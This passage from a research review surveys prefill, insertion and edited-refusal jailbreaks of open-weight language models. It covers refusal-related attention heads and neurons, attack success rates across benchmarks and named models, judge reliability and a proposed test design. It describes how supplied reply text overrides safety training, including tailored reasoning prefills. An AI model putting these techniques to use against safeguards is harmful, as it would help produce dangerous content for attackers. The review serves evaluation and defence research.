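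Strengthening these heads had the expected effects in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives attack success rates on three collections of harmful requests.

| Collection | Unchanged model | Three safety heads strengthened | Three continuation heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

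In another test, Deng and colleagues used the identified heads to push the model towards refusing, which lowered the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 26% to 11%. Using random heads instead lowered it only to 24%.

They then asked whether the safety heads help a model recognise harm or act on it. They told the models to reverse their usual answers, accepting harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A model that recognises harm can follow this instruction, but one that automatically refuses anything harmful will fail. With its safety heads switched off, Llama-2 identified 51.5% of harmful requests, down from 89%. Strengthening the heads raised this to 96.2%. In Qwen2.5, by contrast, switching the heads off left the score at 97.1%, while strengthening them reduced it to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused even when refusing meant calling the request harmless.

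Llama-2's safety heads therefore mainly support recognition, while Qwen2.5's mainly support refusing. This complicates any general claim that recognition survives an attack intact. A prefill can't alter the harm reading at the prompt, but in Llama-2 some of the same heads appear to support both recognising harm and resisting a harmful continuation. If a prefill or an edit weakened these heads' contribution during the reply, the model could also become worse at recognising harm there. Deng and colleagues did not measure this. The replies they studied were at most 32 tokens long, and they tested only one kind of attack.

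A head can influence a close decision without being necessary for refusal in general. This could explain why Kwon's results seem to conflict with the idea of important individual heads. Switching off any single one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusals intact, but Kwon used ordinary harmful requests that the model refused every time, so the loss of one head could easily go unnoticed. Deng and colleagues tested models under an attack that sometimes succeeded, when a small change could alter the outcome. They also used different models and strengthened several heads at once.

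Some attention heads also work against refusal in models that reason before answering. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track these models' tendency to refuse harmful requests and found that it dropped sharply near the end of the reasoning, and that these heads contributed to the drop. An edit to the answer would therefore come after the tendency to refuse had already weakened, even if the reasoning had pointed towards refusing.

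### Refusals that wait for the end of a sentence

Grammar may also affect when a model can return to refusing. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* reports that when models continued unfinished user requests, they tended to refuse only after completing the harmful sentence. Telling them not to end the sentence delayed the refusal further.

The chat format nearly closed the gap between unfinished and complete requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without it, the model gave harmful answers to 57.9% of unfinished requests and 32.9% of complete ones. With it, the figures were 18.2% and 16.7%. In Qwen3-4B, the gap remained large with the format, at 65.5% against 42.4%. The tests without the format are closer to an edited reply in one respect, because the model continues from the broken sentence with no marker in between.

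*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* also looked for the cause inside the multilayer perceptrons, which are made up of small units called neurons. It labelled neurons as termination neurons if their activity rose at full stops and other sentence-ending marks. Moderately strengthening them in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B led to more immediate refusals and fewer harmful replies. Strengthening them further produced unrelated text.

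Continuation neurons were those more active when the model was told to keep writing than when it was told to stop. Strengthening them increased harmful replies. They don't seem specific to harm, because strengthening them also made the model answer more of the harmless requests it would otherwise have refused. Strengthening them may weaken refusals in general, and ending a sentence may be only part of the effect. In the same work, training models to break off such sentences with a refusal carried over poorly to other kinds of unfinished request.

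So where the new text in an edited refusal stops may matter as much as its length. Suppose the library reader keeps "I am sorry" and then adds "The murderer is the". The model may complete the sentence with the culprit's name, revealing the ending, before it apologises again. If her addition ends with a full stop before any name appears, the model has an earlier chance to return to its refusal.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

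All three lines of work attribute harmful continuations largely to the model's general tendency to continue text. Safety training makes the model more likely to refuse, but the words already in the response can outweigh that effect. None of these explanations requires the model to have mistaken the original request for a harmless one.

The three studies differ about where that competition takes place. Kwon found no single direction or head that controls refusal and concluded that the decision is spread across many activations. Deng and colleagues found a small set of influential heads. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* emphasises neurons linked to sentence endings, which make up a small share of the total. These findings could all be true of the same model, since some parts of a distributed process can still have more influence than others, but none of the studies tested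 all of them together.

The disagreement about timing is harder to resolve. In the tests of unfinished requests, refusals often returned after a sentence. They rarely did after Kwon's prefill, even in the 50 longer replies, which ran to 200 tokens and usually had room for several sentences. The difference may be due to the models, which were not the same. It may also be that a prefill that promises an answer keeps the model answering for the whole reply, whereas a broken sentence does so only until the sentence ends. An edited refusal could behave like either. An experiment could test this by keeping the same part of a refusal, ending the new text either mid-sentence or at a full stop, and separately varying how firmly that text promises an answer.

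## How is vulnerability measured?

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack produces a reply judged harmful. The rate depends heavily on how they score the replies. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a fixed prefill on 100 harmful requests and scored the replies with two automated judges. The success rate was 28% with one judge and 71% with the other.

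A rate also depends on the requests, the place and length of the changed text, the number of attempts and the score that counts as success. The Dakota State abstracts omit most of these details.

### The requests

Most studies take their requests from a benchmark, a published set of test items that often comes with scoring rules. The widely used AdvBench has 520 requests, all written by a language model, and they are repetitive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions, and *The AI Safety Illusion* classed more than 11% of the set as near-duplicates. A model's reaction to one topic can therefore count many times.

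*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful tasks, 400 text-only and 110 with an image. A hundred of the text tasks come with background material that makes the answer hard to find elsewhere. In a small test, one of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 of these hundred tasks and found none, but found answers to half of 20 tasks from the AdvBench benchmark. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), both benchmarks overuse openly alarming words, whereas people with harmful aims rarely state them so plainly. Models may therefore refuse benchmark requests more readily than real ones.

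JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has only 100 harmful requests, but pairs each with a harmless one on the same topic so that researchers can also measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Of the harmful requests, 45% come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition, so similar results on these benchmarks are not fully independent evidence. JailbreakBench's rules forbid prefills, so its public rankings don't cover them, but other researchers use its requests to test prefills.

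The remaining two benchmarks have opposite strengths. StrongREJECT contains 313 requests in six categories. Souly and colleagues made replies easy to check by choosing requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. But Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) object in *ClearHarm* that some of these requests are dual-use. Deleting one word can make such a request acceptable to any developer while the answer stays nearly as useful to an attacker.

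ClearHarm is a small set of 179 requests about weapons and malicious code. A language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) wrote the requests, and Hollinsworth and colleagues selected them to have only offensive uses. Answers to them are harder to verify. Struppek and colleagues, who used ClearHarm as their main benchmark, did not check whether harmful replies were factually correct, because that would have required sensitive expertise.

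### The place and length of the changed text

A study can test a model at one depth in the reply or at many. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) had a deliberately misaligned model write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They cut each answer after d tokens, had the tested model continue from there, and checked the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. Repeating this for values of d from dozens to thousands gives a curve of how quickly refusals disappear as the harmful text gets longer.

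When a program inserts text where a refusal is likely, the insertion point varies by model. In Chae and colleagues' experiments, it was often the first or second token for Qwen2.5-7B and around the third for Llama-3.1-8B, though sometimes as late as the sixteenth. It was usually later for Mistral-7B. Each model's success rate therefore combines results from several insertion points, and a difference between two models may partly reflect where the program inserted the text.

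The measured success rate also depends on how much text the model may write afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues found that this limit alone could change the rate by up to 30% under phrase matching, which counts a reply as a success unless it contains a known refusal phrase. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench uses 150 by default and Struppek and colleagues allowed 4,096. A short limit is a particular problem for edited refusals, because a model might write two paragraphs of an answer before it goes back to refusing.

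### Counting attempts

An attacker who runs a model locally can retry a request as often as they like. Struppek and colleagues therefore tested each request with 23 kinds of prefill, which they call strategies, and five variants of each, for a total of 115 attempts per request.

Let h(r, a, v) be the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for the reply to request r after variant v of strategy a. The attempt succeeds, and S(r, a, v) equals 1, if the score is at least 0.8. Otherwise S equals 0. With |R| requests in total, there are three ways to turn these results into a rate:

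per-attempt rate = the average of S(r, a, v) over all requests, strategies and variants

best-strategy rate = maxₐ (1/|R|) Σᵣ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)

any-strategy rate = (1/|R|) Σᵣ maxₐ,ᵥ S(r, a, v)

Struppek and colleagues report two rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the most successful strategy works, where a strategy works if any of its five variants does. The any-strategy rate is the share of requests on which at least one of the 115 attempts works. If the two most successful strategies each work on a different half of the requests, the best-strategy rate is 50% and the any-strategy rate is 100%. The paper does not report the per-attempt rate, which is the chance that an attacker succeeds in one try with a strategy and variant picked at random.

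Repeated attempts can make a rare failure look common. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% chance of answering a harmful request on each independent attempt, the chance that it answers at least once is about 5% for five attempts and 69% for 115. An any-strategy rate of 69% could therefore come from prefills that have no effect. To find out what the prefills add, researchers need a baseline with the same number of attempts. Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without a prefill. Repeated attempts can raise the any-strategy rate substantially. Without a prefill, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 33.5% on the best-strategy measure and 92.2% on the any-strategy measure.

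Picking the best of 23 strategies also inflates the result. If every strategy had a true success rate of 5% after five attempts, the best would still score around 8% on 179 requests by chance. Struppek and colleagues allow for this by dividing the 115 baseline replies into 23 groups of five and reporting the best group.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 1% per attempt could mean that the model always answers 1% of requests and never answers the rest, in which case trying each request 115 times would succeed no more often than trying it once. So the per-attempt rate alone can't predict the success rate over repeated attempts. Repeating an unchanged request also helps only if the model samples tokens randomly. HarmBench and JailbreakBench make the model choose the most probable token every time, so the same request should produce the same reply.

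### Judging the reply

The judge that needs the least computation is a list of refusal phrases. A guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or replies as harmful or harmless, takes the content into account. Researchers can also instruct a general-purpose language model to act as the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 replies, 100 of which were to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

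| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies counted as harmful | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Phrase matching measures vulnerability poorly because many replies neither refuse nor help. Suppose the library reader types "The murderer is the" and the model continues "person you would least suspect". The reply contains no refusal, but it doesn't reveal the ending. In other cases, a model agrees enthusiastically but writes nothing useful, or produces nonsense.

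Graded judges try to separate such replies from real help. The StrongREJECT judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 4 for persuasiveness scores 0.5.

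Souly and colleagues compared the StrongREJECT judge and phrase matching with the median rating of five people on 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and the judge by 0.01. Phrase matching also tended to rank attacks in the wrong order. One reason is that the attacks best at overcoming refusals also tended to make the answers worse. Souly and colleagues confirmed this by applying 37 attacks to a model without safety training, which would answer even without an attack. Nearly all of these attacks rewrite the request, so the finding may not apply to prefills or edits.

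A more recent comparison also favours judges that break the decision into parts. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two collections of replies that people had labelled. The most accurate, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each one. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of replies in the first collection and 95.2% in the second. Its developers also built the first collection, which could have favoured it, but JADES was the most accurate judge on both.

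The HarmBench classifier did well in comparisons by Mu and by Souly and colleagues, although it has many false positives in the table. Chao and colleagues traced many of those errors to the 100 harmless examples, so a judge's accuracy depends on the mix of replies it assesses.

Judges also differ in what they count as success. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the task, even if the code doesn't work, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safety from its competence. StrongREJECT measures how much an attacker gains. The HarmBench rule is closer to testing whether a refusal survives, while the StrongREJECT score is more useful for estimating the damage if it doesn't.

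The success threshold also matters. Struppek and colleagues use 0.8, equivalent to 4 out of 5 on their graded judge's scale, which excludes partial help. JADES counts scores of 0.25 and above as successes, which includes partial help.

### Small errors, many attempts

When each request gets one attempt, a judge's false successes and missed successes can partly cancel out in the overall success rate. On one of Mu's collections, the JailbreakBench judge labelled 85.5% of replies correctly. About a third of the replies it labelled as successes were failures, but it also missed some real successes. The published figures imply that it would have reported a success rate of about 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels.

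With 115 attempts per request, the judge's errors no longer cancel out. A missed success matters little if another attempt succeeds, but one false positive makes the whole request count as a success. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies at random, it would report success on 69% of requests even if the model never wrote anything harmful. A matched baseline doesn't fully solve this, because most baseline replies are probably plain refusals, which are easier to classify than evasive or muddled replies after a prefill.

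Using two judges and keeping the lower score, as Struppek and colleagues did, makes false positives less likely to count as successes. They combined GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which rated how far each reply would help someone do harm, with Qwen3Guard, which only labelled replies as harmful or not. An attempt counted as a success only if both judges scored it above the threshold. If each judge had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag the same reply once in 10,000 cases. Over 115 attempts, the chance of at least one false success would be about 1%, compared with 69% for a single judge.

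The two judges' scores differed often enough for the choice of judge to matter. For Qwen3-14B's base version without a prefill, the best-strategy rate was 36.3% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 75.4% with Qwen3Guard and 33.5% with the lower score. Struppek and colleagues call the lower score a conservative bound. It is conservative compared with either judge alone, but both judges can still be wrong about the same response, especially if it is confident, well-organised nonsense.

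### Text that the model did not write

A judge that reads the whole reply may count the attacker's text against the model. Suppose the library reader types "The murderer is the butler" and the model adds "I can't discuss the ending of this book." The full reply reveals the ending, even though the model declined to discuss it. Struppek and colleagues avoided this error by showing both judges only the request and the text the model generated, without the prefill.

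Hiding the supplied text from the judge can also cause the opposite error. If the supplied text ends with "The murderer is the" and the model adds "butler", the judge sees only that word and may not recognise it as the answer. A researcher could handle both errors by having the judge score the supplied text alone and then the full reply, and counting only the increase.

Edited refusals are also hard to score because some of the supplied text declines the request. If the edit keeps "I am sorry", phrase matching on the full reply will find a refusal even when the model goes on to name the murderer. More sophisticated judges can make similar mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues tested several judges on three unusual kinds of reply, including replies that first refused and then carried out the harmful task. Many of the judges used in earlier studies were unreliable on these replies. A successful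 edited refusal often declines first and then complies, so researchers should check a judge on such replies before relying on it.

Evaluators must also decide how to score the reverse order, in which harmful text comes before a refusal. Some reasoning models tested by Struppek and colleagues wrote detailed harmful content in their working text and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these replies as successful attacks because an attacker can read the working text. A test that only checks for a refusal would count them as safe. For an edited refusal, it makes sense to record whether the model refused again and how much harmful content it wrote before then.

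### What a direct test would need

Struppek and colleagues list inserting further text after a refusal as a question for future research. A direct test would need at least nine conditions to be useful. It should vary the amount of refusal kept and the kind of text inserted separately, because changing both at once would hide which one affected the result.

| | Nothing inserted | Harmless remark inserted | Start of an answer inserted |
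|---|---|---|---|
| **No refusal kept** | Ordinary reply | Harmless prefill | Ordinary prefill |
| **First words kept** | Refusal resumed partway | Harmless edit | Edited refusal |
| **Whole refusal kept** | Refusal resumed at its end | Harmless addition | Refusal followed by the start of an answer |

The right-hand column shows how much protection the remaining refusal text gives after someone adds the start of an answer. The middle column is a control, since any interruption might disrupt a refusal. The harmless remarks should be about as long as the answer openings and end at the same kind of point, because stopping mid-sentence may itself have an effect.

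The unedited resumptions in the left-hand column check that the software resumes text correctly. Pausing alone changes nothing for the model, so a refusal resumed partway should turn out like an uninterrupted one. If it doesn't, the program may have split the text into different tokens when it restarted, or lost one of the chat markers.

The experiment can only use requests that the model refuses, because it needs a refusal to edit. The experimenter should save one refusal per request, use it in every condition and report how many requests were dropped because the model answered them immediately. It would also be useful to include harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, since editing those refusals would test whether the model can return to declining without the test producing anything dangerous. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, so many such refusals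 are available.

Every condition needs the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings. An experimenter who tries several inserted texts and wants to report the most effective one should choose it on one set of requests and measure it on another. HarmBench already splits its tasks this way, with 100 for development and 410 for testing. People who don't know which condition a reply came from should check a sample of the judge's decisions.

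The results also need a margin of error. For a single rate based on n different requests, Souly and colleagues give a worst-case margin of

1.64 × √(0.25/n)

at 90% confidence. This is 4.6 percentage points for StrongREJECT's 313 requests, and the same formula gives 6.1 points for ClearHarm's 179. Five replies to one request don't count as five requests, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

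Using the same requests in every condition makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 179 requests, 120 lead to harmful replies when the edit removes the whole refusal and 100 do when it keeps the first words, a difference of 11 percentage points. If the two conditions used different requests, the margin of error on that difference would be about 8 points. If they used the same requests, and keeping the first words prevented 25 harmful replies, caused 5 new ones and left the other 149 outcomes unchanged, the margin would be about 5 points.

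## How often do open-weight models fail?

Published results cover only part of that comparison, and few involve a visible refusal. Lyu and colleagues' test comes closest, because it kept the beginning of a refusal. The Dakota State project may have deleted the whole refusal. The larger studies tested insertions where a refusal was likely, prefills and deep resumptions.

The prefill rates are still relevant to editing, because deleting the whole refusal makes an edit equivalent to a prefill. If prefills get harmful replies to 90% of requests, someone free to make any edit can do at least as well, provided they also delete any reasoning that led to the refusal.

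Because the studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a stronger attack.

### Inserting text when a refusal becomes likely

Chae and colleagues needed harmful replies as examples for safety training, but well-trained models rarely write them. Their program inserted text when a model's token probabilities showed signs of a coming refusal, often before any refusal was visible. They tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using requests from four benchmarks, and had four automated judges score the replies.

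| Model | Harmful replies, no attack | Harmful replies, with insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.15% | 61.04% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.76% | 59.68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.69% | 58.50% |

The paper reports these averages across benchmarks and judges. They are hard to reproduce, because a plain average of the sixteen rates it gives for each model is 66% to 69% for the attack. The rise is large either way, but the decimals are not very reliable.

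Without an attack, Mistral-7B gave harmful replies about twelve times as often as Llama-3.1-8B. With the insertion, the rates for all three models were within three points of one another. The shallow-alignment account would predict this if the models differ mainly in how reliably they open with a refusal, and much less in how they continue after a different opening.

GPTFuzzer attacks the request instead, by wrapping it in a misleading template. It got harmful replies from Mistral-7B 59.03% of the time, almost the same rate as the insertion. On Llama-3.1-8B the rate was 1.89%, slightly lower than for asking directly. Llama's training protected it well against these templates but poorly against text inserted into its own reply.

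Failure rates also depended on the choice of requests. For Llama-3.1-8B with the insertion, the four judges gave rates of 87% to 94% on AdvBench, but 44% to 63% on HarmBench.

### Does the timing of the insertion matter?

Chae and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B a fixed prefill and compared the results using two of the judges.

| Benchmark | StrongREJECT judge, prefill | StrongREJECT judge, insertion | GPT-4o judge, prefill | GPT-4o judge, insertion |
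|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 28.0% | 64.0% | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| HarmBench | 12.5% | 52.5% | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| HEx-PHI | 33.1% | 72.1% | 68.0% | 72.9% |
| AdvBench | 27.1% | 91.4% | 74.2% | 93.9% |

The paper concludes that text in a fixed position is not enough and that responding to the model's own refusal signals is crucial. Its table supports a weaker claim. When GPT-4o judged the replies, insertion beat the prefill by only two to five points on three of the four benchmarks. The large gaps come from the StrongREJECT judge, which gives higher scores to specific and convincing replies.

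The two attacks differed in more than timing. Models often ended their replies soon after the inserted text, so the insertion attack had a second rule that kept them writing when they first tried to stop. Its replies averaged 245 tokens and 17 sentences, compared with 155 tokens and 7 sentences for the fixed prefill. Longer replies have more room for detail, so the second rule could account for much of the difference in StrongREJECT scores. To isolate the effect of timing, an experimenter would have to apply that rule to both attacks or to neither.

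In a side experiment that bears more directly on visible refusals, Chae and colleagues varied how strong the signs of refusal had to be before the program made its insertion. When the program waited for much stronger signs, the share of harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench fell from 67% to 33% according to one judge, and from 57% to 29% according to another. Chae and colleagues explain that the program could then make the insertion too late, once the model had committed to refusing, or not make it at all.

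If the program inserted the text late and the model still refused, the refusal words already in the reply may have kept it refusing. If the program never inserted anything, the extra refusals were ordinary ones and aren't evidence of how edits affect refusals. The published rates don't distinguish these cases, although it would be easy to count the replies that received an insertion.

The paper also gives an example in which the model had written most of a sentence urging caution before the insertion. The model then gave the harmful content while advising against using it. This shows that a warning can stay in the reply, and even continue, without stopping the answer. Chae and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their attack, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

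### Prefills on larger and newer models

Struppek and colleagues ran the broadest prefill study, with 23 strategies and 50 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. Every model they tested gave some harmful replies after a prefill.

They looked most closely at six large, recent models. On the 179 ClearHarm requests, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and the version of Qwen3-Next that answers without a reasoning stage. The GPT-OSS figure comes from prefilling the final answer and skipping the reasoning. For the reasoning version, Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best strategy succeeded on only about 32%. When a request counted as a success if any of the 115 attempts worked, the rate approached 100% for nearly all the models and reached 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

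The any-strategy rates are less striking for models with high baselines. Without any prefill, the updated DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests harmfully at least once in 115 attempts, so prefills can have added at most 17 percentage points to its any-strategy rate. Most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also had high baselines. Kimi-K2-Thinking shows the effect of prefills more clearly, because it was among the most reliable refusers when asked directly but failed on more than 90% of requests under the best strategy.

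Averaged over the six models, the most effective strategy worked on 73.7% of requests, while a stock phrase of agreement worked on only 19.6%. Strategies that garbled the text were also weak, and some strategies worked on only some models. A developer who tested only a stock phrase could easily conclude that a vulnerable model was fairly safe. A test of edited refusals that tried only one inserted text would have the same problem.

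Nothing in Struppek and colleagues' data suggests that larger models are safer against prefills. Within most model families, small and large versions had similar any-strategy rates, but many of those rates were close to 100%, which leaves almost no room for a difference to appear. Comparing best-strategy or per-attempt rates would be more informative. The only clear difference was in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, where the larger models were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the reason may be its different architecture, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, but one family is not enough evidence to confirm this.

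Newer small models are no better protected. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested a defence on several models and also reported how they behaved without it. Each model got one attempt per request and always chose its most probable next token. The HarmBench classifier judged only the text the model itself added. The table gives the undefended models' results on the StrongREJECT requests.

| Model | No prefill | Short fixed prefill | 500-token prefill |
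|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |

The two newer models did better than the older Llama model on direct requests, giving no harmful replies, but worse with the short prefill, where the models ranked in the same order on AdvBench and HarmBench. A model's record on direct requests was therefore a poor guide to its behavior after a prefill. The rates may be somewhat high, since the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about a quarter of harmless replies in the comparison by Chao and colleagues, but that error is unlikely to explain a jump from 0% to 82.7%.

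A single short prefill succeeded much more often here than the stock phrase did on the six large models. The wording, requests, judge and success threshold all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to model size. Yang and colleagues also switched off the reasoning stage in Qwen3.5-4B, and results from other models suggest this could make a large difference.

### Models that reason before answering

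An attacker can put a prefill in two places in a reasoning model's output, at the start of the working text or at the start of the final answer, and Struppek and colleagues tried both.

When researchers prefilled the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, successful attacks typically produced almost all of the harmful content in the reasoning, and the models often then refused in the final answer. When the researchers read successful examples, they usually found well-organised instructions or finished code in the reasoning.

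Struppek and colleagues counted such replies as successes, so their headline rates for these models are the share of requests that produced harmful text anywhere in the output. The share with a harmful final answer is probably lower.

GPT-OSS-120B had an any-strategy rate of only 25% with prefills in its reasoning stage, meaning that all 115 attempts failed on three quarters of the requests. The model usually wrote a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and then refused. When Struppek and colleagues skipped the reasoning and prefilled the final answer instead, the rate rose to at least 99%.

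The comparison used the same model and the same requests. GPT-OSS could return to refusing after text that someone else had supplied, as long as it could reason before answering. When it could not reason first, it almost always failed on at least one attempt.

But an attacker can also write part of the reasoning. A prefill tailored to GPT-OSS succeeded on 92.2% of requests with the model's reasoning stage in use. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill raised the success rate from about 32% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when the researchers also cut short the reasoning that followed. The 25% figure for GPT-OSS therefore measures its resistance to general-purpose prefills, and quoting it as the model's overall vulnerability would be misleading.

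Attempts to skip the reasoning stage don't always work. Qwen3-Next and the Qwen3-2507 models mostly reasoned anyway. Skipping reasoning can also make answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B normally scored 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but its accuracy fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy, when it answered without reasoning. With the tailored prefill, it fell by only 4.8 points.

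The loss of accuracy may matter little for the harmful requests in this study, which mostly ask for general information and need limited reasoning. It could have a larger effect on more technical requests. Struppek and colleagues expect prefills to work on those too, but they didn't test any and caution that the quality of the answers may differ.

### Resuming deep inside a harmful answer

To test deep resumption, Zhang and colleagues used long harmful answers from a GPT model they had retrained until it complied with every request in four benchmarks. They had nine open-weight models, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to GPT-OSS-120B, continue those answers from points up to 2,500 tokens in.

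On AdvBench, 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. At 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests, 1.3% of HEx-PHI requests and none from the other two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model that accepted prefills, was also vulnerable, refusing less than 25% of the time at 100 tokens.

Most of the fall happened within 25 tokens, so greater depth had little protection left to remove. The curve may reflect the kind of opening as much as the depth. In the examples Zhang and colleagues print, the harmful answers start by emphatically promising to answer in full. Kwon found it much harder to restore refusals after a committed opening than after a vague one. If the harmful answers had started more hesitantly, the models might have refused more often at 25 tokens, and the effect of depth would be easier to see.

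The test also looks only for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens and doesn't measure harm. A model that stopped helping after 60 tokens, or drifted into harmless generalities, would count as having failed to refuse. Yang and colleagues provide a partial check, because they judged the harmfulness of up to 512 new tokens after a 500-token harmful prefill. Across three models and three benchmarks, 83% to 94% of the continuations were harmful, so a small share of replies turned out harmless despite the long harmful beginning.

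Yang and colleagues also tracked the models' activations through the prefill. They linked the activations to words in the model's vocabulary to measure one signal for refusal words and another for words about harm. Both signals weakened during the prefill, but only the refusal signal had fallen to the level normal for harmless requests by the end. The refusal signal recovered more strongly during the reply when an attack failed than when it succeeded.

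That pattern suggests an edited refusal could differ from all these tests because its surviving words might keep the refusal signal higher when the model resumes. Yang and colleagues used prefills meant to draw the model into answering, so their measurements can't show how much a remaining apology would help.

### Edits that leave some of the refusal

The evidence is mixed on whether refusal text left in a response keeps a model refusing. In an experiment by Qi and colleagues, the opening of a refusal was enough to make base models decline most harmful requests. In a test by Lyu and colleagues, however, a short harmful passage usually overcame the refusal opening.

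Even without an edit, a model that starts to refuse may not continue refusing. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model, after it had been fine-tuned on harmful material. The study sorted 110 HarmBench requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal. Harmful continuations remained common even when that probability was high. This gives some reason to doubt that a model will keep refusing once it has started, but it is only a hint, because the fine-tuning had damaged the model's safety training and a high probability of refusing is not the same as having refusal words already in the reply.

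How a refusal begins may also matter. When Chae and colleagues collected safe replies to 2,000 harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B tended to say directly that it couldn't help, Qwen2.5-7B tended to apologise first, and Mistral-7B often began with a general note of caution. An edit that keeps the first few words would therefore leave a different kind of opening for each model. Qi and colleagues found that an apology alone protected base models less well than a statement that the model was unable to help. If so, the words left in Llama's reply should protect it best and those left in Mistral's perhaps least, though this is a guess that would be easy to test.

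For models that reason, a researcher also needs to know how settled the refusal was before the edit. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes a way to measure this. It cuts the model's reasoning after each sentence, lets the model continue ten times from each cut with the text unchanged, and scores the replies with the StrongREJECT judge. The scores show how the likely outcome changes with each sentence. The study used requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on how its reasoning went.

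An editing experiment could resume from each of the same cuts with and without an edit, because the unedited replies are needed to judge what the edit changed. Suppose 60% of replies are harmful after an edit. If 50% of the unedited replies from that point are also harmful, the edit has had little effect. If none are, it has undone a settled refusal.

The existing rates are least useful for large reasoning models. Struppek and colleagues left insertions after a refusal to future work, but their GPT-OSS results show that reasoning after a prefill can bring the refusal back. When a final answer is edited, however, the new text comes after the model has finished reasoning and decided to refuse. That earlier reasoning might keep the model refusing, or the most recent words might matter more. We can't tell which from the prefill rates, because in those tests the model either reasoned after the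 supplied text or did not reason at all.

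## Can training make a model refuse again?

Most of these failures come from models trained on few replies that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. Developers can write such replies and train on them. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2024 and called the goal deep alignment. Other researchers have since trained models to prefer a refusal over an answer obtained by an attack, to state a decision before replying, or to withdraw text they already wrote. All of these methods target problems other than edited refusals, so their value against an edit is partly inferred.

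### Training on replies that turn back

The method needs three texts: a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. A program keeps the first k tokens of the harmful answer and attaches the whole refusal to them. In the library example, h might be "The murderer is the butler" and r "I am sorry but I cannot reveal the ending". With k = 3, the training reply is

"The murderer is I am sorry but I cannot reveal the ending".

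Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such text isn't coherent language, which helps explain its absence from ordinary training data.

The harmful opening has length k. In half of the training draws, k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half, the program picks k from 1 to 100 with equal probability, so the model can't just learn to start refusing at one fixed position.

A model that trained only on refusals might start refusing everything. Qi and colleagues therefore added harmless instructions, paired with the answers the model had given before this training. The model's parameters change to minimise

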